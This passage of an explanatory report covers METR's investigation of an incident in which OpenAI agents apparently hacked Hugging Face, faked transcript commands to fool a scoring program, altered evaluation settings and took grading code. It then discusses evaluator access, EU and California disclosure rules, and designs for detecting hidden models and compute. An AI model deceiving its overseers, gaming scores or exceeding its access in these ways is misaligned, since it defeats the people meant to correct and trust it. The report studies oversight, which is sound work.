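| Subject | What the investigators saw | What they accepted from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' messages | 1.2 million entries from the main message board, making up over 70,000 messages and files | That this board held at least 95% of the messages sent through the same software |
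| The agents' actions and reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts, with raw chains of thought | That OpenAI had removed nothing from the transcripts |
| The model behind about 95% of the agents | Its transcripts, but not the model, which OpenAI had shut away after the incident | That it was a research model not intended for release |
| The start of the incident | Activity from July 7 onwards | That a model first gained administrator access to the software on June 26 |

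During its first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR already had some of these.

METR then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good way to test whether the transcripts are complete, because omitting an agent's transcript would leave messages with no known author. But OpenAI supplied both sets of records, so the check would miss an agent that had been removed from both.

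The scope was also narrow. OpenAI chose the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover the agents' earlier use of message boards during training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR had argued that a full investigation should trace the misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess the planned fixes, which could take weeks or months.

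OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report. It allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had over 100. METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. It also acknowledged that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stood by its findings. Readers can't check these claims, so they have to trust METR's judgement as well as OpenAI's records.

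The investigators also had to trust an AI model. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. About 5% of the attacking agents had used the same model. The analysis agents made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for a chart, and often took the side of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have noticed them.

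The investigation resembled an AAL-2 audit in its use of logs and staff interviews, but its six-day length and narrow scope were closer to AAL-1. It still gave the public much more information than OpenAI's own account did. According to Fortune (2026), METR and Redwood published 91 pages and OpenAI published 37.

### When the developer's own records are wrong

Some of the transcripts METR received were false, although nobody at OpenAI had altered them. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, so they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one case, an agent appeared to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

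METR found clear evidence of such faked commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious experiments. METR looked for subtler fakes and found none, but convincing ones would be hard to spot.

The message board may also have changed before anyone copied it. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the software that held the board, and OpenAI made its copy on July 20. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had edited or deleted messages but could not rule it out.

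On July 19, according to OpenAI, agents also gained extensive control of some of the company's own research systems. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI says the agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. A developer that didn't notice such a change could publish exactly the scores its computers recorded and still make a false claim about the evaluation. Hashing the settings in a secure enclave would help, as would keeping a log on a system the agents could not reach.

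OpenAI was also slow to learn what its agents had done. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until July 20, after investigating an alert from its security software. Before then, it could have sincerely denied any involvement.

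OpenAI's first explanation also needed correcting. On July 21 it said the models had broken in to get the test solutions, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. The August reports traced the incident back to May and gave a different motive. According to them, agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could avoid being caught. An overseer who relied on OpenAI's July statement would have misunderstood the incident, even if the company had reported everything it knew.

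### What employees may tell outsiders

METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who helped it understand how the company had assembled the datasets. Two months later, a dispute over three dismissals raised doubts about how freely employees can have such conversations.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that, according to the company, an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, but it did not describe the violations more specifically.

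The researchers gave a different account. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

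Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company needs to enforce confidentiality, since it will not show secrets to evaluators if its staff or the evaluators leak them. But if employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator might get them fired, they will probably say less, and the evaluator may never know what they left out.

OpenAI has since written rules for some of these conversations. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff would examine models and safeguards from inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the access was much narrower than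 Altman had promised. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They cannot publish what they learn from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions (Apollo, quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that the industry has no standards yet for such work, and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships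 with assessors over time.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar limits on a six-week project that begins in early December. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will be able to treat an unjustified refusal as a bad sign, as Brundage and his colleagues advise auditors to do.

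Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was also internal-only. If Transluce found something equally worrying in another internal model, it would include the finding in its full report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but would have to leave it out of the public version.

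The four organisations also have different relationships with OpenAI. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. METR will set its own priorities when it searches OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for misbehaviour, within the access the two agree on. A regulator should probably give METR's findings more weight than Goodfire's as an outside check.

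### What the law requires developers to disclose

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out one way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined. Developers of the most capable models who sign the safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office their framework for managing severe risks. They also submit a report with their risk assessment and test results before they release a model. They must have independent evaluators test the model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators.

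California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a risk framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to use outside evaluators.

| Disclosure | Who receives it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
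| EU: risk framework and model report | The AI Office; the public gets summaries where they help to manage the risk | Outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions; the AI Office may investigate |
| EU: serious incidents | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | The AI Office may investigate |
| California: risk framework and release report | The public | No outside check required |
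| California: assessments of risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No outside check required |
| California: critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services | No outside check required |

Since August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to demand documents, test models itself, appoint independent experts and fine developers. It does not have to use these powers for every report, so a developer's submission may go unchecked. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The penalty gives developers a reason to be honest, but someone still has to discover that a statement is false before it can be enforced.

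Incident reports also depend on which incidents the developer notices and how it classifies them. California generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. The developer is the first to judge whether the July incident qualifies, and lawyers could argue about it because ExploitGym tested hacking, but the agents faked commands to fool a scoring program.

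Employees may be the best source of information about an incident that a company has misreported or left out. SB 53 forbids large developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Outside evaluators are not on that list, so the provision would not protect a researcher who took the same concern to METR.

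## Proposals for detecting undisclosed models and computation

Employees can reveal what a company has left out, but an overseer can't count on any of them doing so. Researchers have therefore designed technical ways to check completeness claims, such as a developer's claim that it has no undisclosed models or training runs. Most of these designs have not been built. They replace trust in the developer mainly with trust in a complete list of its chips and in the people who guard and inspect its buildings.

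### A hidden copy beside a verified service

Suppose a developer publishes a commitment to its weights, runs its safety filter in an attested enclave, and attaches a valid zero-knowledge proof to every public reply. It also runs an unfiltered copy of the same model for its own staff, on 64 chips in another building. All the proofs and attestations still pass, because each covers only a computation that the developer submitted. An overseer would learn nothing about the copy however many public replies it checked, because the copy produced none of them.

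Completeness, the claim that the developer ran nothing beyond what it disclosed, is the hardest of the five claims to verify, because proving that some computation happened doesn't rule out others. For example, the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for OpenAI's internal use only, so even a proof for every ChatGPT reply would not have revealed that it existed. The overseer therefore needs a record that the developer can't leave things out of, such as a list of every chip or a log of all traffic in and out of a data centre.

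### Counting chips and their working hours

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. AI chips pass through a narrow supply chain that governments could monitor. Inspectors would count a developer's declared chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They could start at once if governments gave them access, but they would miss any chips smuggled away before the first count.

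With a full list of chips, an overseer can try *compute accounting*. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the overseer verifies it and works out how much time is unexplained:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − verified chip-hours

For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verified entries cover 6.9 million, 300,000 are unaccounted for. The developer can't have used these chips for a hidden training run that needed 5 million. But 64 chips running an unfiltered copy all month would use about 46,000 chip-hours, well within the unaccounted 300,000. Compute accounting is therefore much better at ruling out large training runs than at ruling out private use of a finished model.

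Ansari describes an early method for verifying the register, which Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights, hash it, and store the hash or send it to a server that the overseer trusts. Inspectors would collect logs from a sample of chips and check them against the developer's record of its training. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for this and wanted both sides to run the checks on a neutral cluster they both trusted. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

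It may also be possible to tell what chips are doing from outside measurements such as power and network use. Ansari cites classifiers that used such measurements to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work. A simpler option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry text replies but not the data that a large training run exchanges. Such limits would hinder hidden training but not stop the developer from running the unfiltered copy.

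An overseer can't assume that a hidden training run needs one huge building, because the run could be spread across small sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections between continents.

### Taps on the data centre's network

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, tries to do without a shared trusted cluster. The 2026 working draft is about a possible agreement between rival states such as the United States and China, and it assumes that a government and all its companies may cheat together. Nobody has built the full system. It would work as follows:

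1. Technicians divide the data centre into groups of perhaps a few hundred AI chips. Each group can communicate with the outside only through a monitored link.
2. A *network tap* on each link copies the traffic and hashes it in small batches. The tap is a simple device that nobody can reprogram, and it handles a customer's question and a software update in the same way.
3. Only the hashes leave the building. The developer receives a copy of the same signal and recomputes the hashes, to confirm that the tap is not sending out anything else.
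4. The developer keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and can add a list of what each stretch of traffic contained.
5. At any later time, the overseer picks some of the hashes at random. The developer must then supply the matching traffic to an isolated room in its own data centre.
6. At least three separate computers in the room check the traffic against the hashes and re-run the computation behind it, using recorded details such as the batch size to get an exact match. The developer trusts one of the computers, the overseer another, and a third party the third.
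7. If the computers agree, a short result leaves the room. When nothing is wrong, this could be just the list of hashes that they checked.

If the unfiltered copy runs in this data centre, its questions and replies must cross a tapped link, so the overseer holds their hashes. When the overseer picks one of these hashes, the developer can hand over the real traffic, which shows a reply that the filter should have blocked. If the developer refuses or submits something else, it fails the check.

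The chance of detecting an undisclosed copy depends on its share of the records, not on the size of the data centre. By the sampling formula, 3,000 random checks would probably expose a copy that accounts for one record in 1,000, but would have only about a 3% chance of exposing one that accounts for one in 100,000. Repeating the 3,000 checks every day for 100 days would raise that chance to 95%.

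Neither side has to trust a chip made by the other. The only parts both sides must trust are enclosures and simple optical components, such as a splitter made by fusing two strands of glass. Both sides can inspect these parts because they contain no logic. For heavy computation, each side's small trusted computer can use a fast, untrusted GPU. The computer gives the GPU the inputs but not the developer's claimed output, so a corrupt GPU can't just return the expected answer.

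### Assumptions and objections

The design relies heavily on physical security. Guards, cameras or sensors must continuously monitor who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, the cabling of the taps, and any suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors must also examine random samples of the optical parts. Cankaya leaves open how to install the equipment securely.

The draft also assumes that a cheating state wants to avoid being caught. Such a state should be deterred if the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of being caught exceeds the gain from cheating. For example, if cheating would gain it $1 billion and being caught would cost it $20 billion, any chance of detection above 5% should be enough. This reasoning fails if the state expects to gain so much from a hidden model that it no longer minds being caught.

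A developer might try to bypass the taps by sending data through radio signals or the power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping such leaks below a few kilobits a second is much more achievable than eliminating them. One kilobit a second carries about 125 characters of plain text a second, faster than people read. The limit would therefore prevent a large hidden service but still allow a single hidden conversation.

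The draft also assumes that the computers in the room can recompute nearly all the traffic leaving the chips from the traffic that went in. A data centre's links also carry traffic from remote logins, file transfers and management software, and the draft includes a question to engineers about how realistic this requirement is. When a check fails, the cause could be cheating, a software bug or a stray cosmic ray. If the overseer treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement could quickly collapse, but if it excuses too many, cheats can blame malfunctions. The two sides would need an agreed procedure for investigating failures, which the draft does not provide.

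One reader objected that the system first needs trustworthy chip tracking, because a government could help its companies build data centres that the overseer doesn't know about. The author agreed but treated this as a separate and mostly political problem. It is a serious gap in a completeness claim, because if the 64 chips are in a building without taps, the system is no better at finding them than a zero-knowledge proof.

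Cankaya's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Some of the parts are already on sale, and Germany's stock exchange operator uses 60 similar devices to record its network traffic. But nobody has built the proposed fixed-circuit device for removing hidden messages from network traffic, and engineers are still testing whether simple splitters work at the speeds of the fastest AI networks. Monitoring training would be harder than monitoring replies, because the chips exchange far more data during training.

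### Testing or redesigning the chips

An overseer could also test whether a chip has spare capacity. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) introduces several such tests. One sends the GPU puzzles and times the answers. On an Nvidia T4, the answers took longer when a small language model was running at the same time, and longer still with a larger one.

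In another test, the verifier stores a large block of random data in the GPU's memory, then requests a hash that depends on it at an unpredictable moment. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the answer arrives late. These tests work without trusted firmware and reveal little about what the developer is computing, but some of them use a lot of power. Monfared and colleagues call the measurements heuristic indicators, not proofs.

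Cankaya suggests a similar method for erasing anything hidden on a group of chips. The overseer fills all their memory with random noise, which leaves no room for a model, and then checks random pieces of the noise. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory and hours for the built-in disks, during which the chips could not do their normal work.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the checks into the hardware. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or *FlexHEG*, is a sealed enclosure containing one or more AI chips and a second processor that can read everything that goes in or out. If somebody tampers with the enclosure, it erases its signing key and can permanently disable the AI chips. The design would be open source so that rival states could examine it.

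The second processors can combine their records into a single statement, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact figure. They could also certify that nobody has trained a model above a given size on a particular set of devices. That would be a completeness claim, but only about those devices, so a developer could still train a larger model on ordinary chips elsewhere.

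The second processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update every three months. A group of governments could control what the updates require. The developer would then keep its secrets but lose some control over its hardware. According to Ansari, Petrie and colleagues concede that states might see fully automatic enforcement as a violation of their sovereignty.

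### Proofs of training

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) proposes combining network taps with cryptography. Before training, the developer commits to its data, starting weights and training procedure. During training, its chips hash selected intermediate results at every step, while taps hash the traffic between machines. An auditor later picks a step at random. The developer reloads the weights from that step, repeats the step, and proves that a random sample of the numbers in it is correct.

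Sampling keeps the proofs manageable. If 1% of the numbers are wrong, a sample of 4,605 misses all of them with probability 0.99^4605, or about one in 10²⁰. The auditor never sees the training procedure but can work out the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, the projected overhead is 2% to 10% of the training cost, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of this comes from making the arithmetic exactly repeatable, which slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in tests of a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. The projection excludes a common technique in which several chips share the work of each layer. Existing repeatable settings reduced communication speed by 64% to 89% for that technique, so the developer would need new software to keep the overhead within 10%.

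Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months if researchers make progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust the weights. They write that nobody has demonstrated this for a model with even a million weights. They presumably mean in the exact floating-point form that their design needs, since they also cite earlier whole-number proofs for larger models. If proving the backward pass turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the system. The current version also does not cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, both important in leading models.

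The developer could also commit in advance to a limit on the computation it will use. Each proof would update a running total, so the developer could not exceed the limit and still produce valid proofs. This would help regulators, since the EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and currently relies on them to report the figure. But a second training run on other chips would have no commitment or running total, so the auditor would need another way to find it.

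### Inspectors, interviews and informants

According to Scher and Thiergart, more access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. For example, an inspector who can open every room in a data centre can count its chips without needing a new kind of chip. Infrared images could help inspectors find undeclared sites by their heat, and electricity records give a rough idea of how much computing a site does. But inspectors can't tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone. Because inspections are occasional, the highest assurance level that Brundage and his colleagues describe combines unannounced visits with continuous monitoring.

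Interviews and whistleblower programmes can uncover facts that counting chips can't, such as whether an unfiltered copy of a model exists and who uses it. Scher and Thiergart expect both methods to be effective and note that both have strong precedents.

Governments could also offer rewards for reports that turn out to be true. Suppose ten people know about a hidden model and each has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is about 40%. A reward that doubled each person's chance to 10% would raise it to about 65%. If 50 people knew, it would be about 92% even without a reward. In practice, a company would choose people it trusted, so the true figures would probably be lower. A small project is also easier to keep secret, and the unfiltered copy might need only a few people.

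### How ready the designs are

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy of hardware mechanisms rates some of these methods. Its "Requires R&D" rating means a method is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Method | What exists | What the developer reveals | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Established practice in nuclear oversight | Its buildings, chips and working routines | Currently deployable |
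| Chip registry | Customs data, but no full registry | Where its chips are and who owns them | Near-term |
| Saved snapshots of weights | Proposal | Hashes, and some training records to a shared cluster | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Proposal | Only agreed statements, if the enclosure holds | Requires R&D |
| Proofs of training | Proposal with some parts tested | Approximate size, number of layers and declared limits | Requires R&D |
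| Network taps with re-computation | Proposal with some parts on sale | Amount of traffic, hashes and results of checks | Not rated |
| GPU timing and memory tests | Built and tested on a few types of GPU | Roughly how busy each GPU is | Not rated |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Established practice | Anything the person knows | Not rated |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are also the least mature. The designers are more optimistic. Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", though they accept that early versions may be less secure. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and add it to existing chips. Seventeen months later, Ansari still listed FlexHEG among the methods without prototypes. Peigné-Lefebvre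 and colleagues, who favour a rival approach, expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years.

Their 36-month estimate also looks optimistic beside Ansari's ratings. In Ansari's September taxonomy, which covers models in use, "requires R&D" means roughly five to ten years. Part of the difference is that a proof of concept takes less time than a finished system. The rating for proofs of training also came two months before the new design, so it doesn't account for it.

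Ansari's ratings can also be too pessimistic. The September taxonomy gave zero-knowledge proofs of replies the same rating because their overhead was far too high for commercial use. Less than two months later, FlashProve made it practical to prove a small sample of a large model's replies. The taxonomy rates 17 of its 20 mechanisms as inadequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Only partial protection is available from the other three, which are enclave attestation, signed tool calls and limits on how fast customers can send requests.
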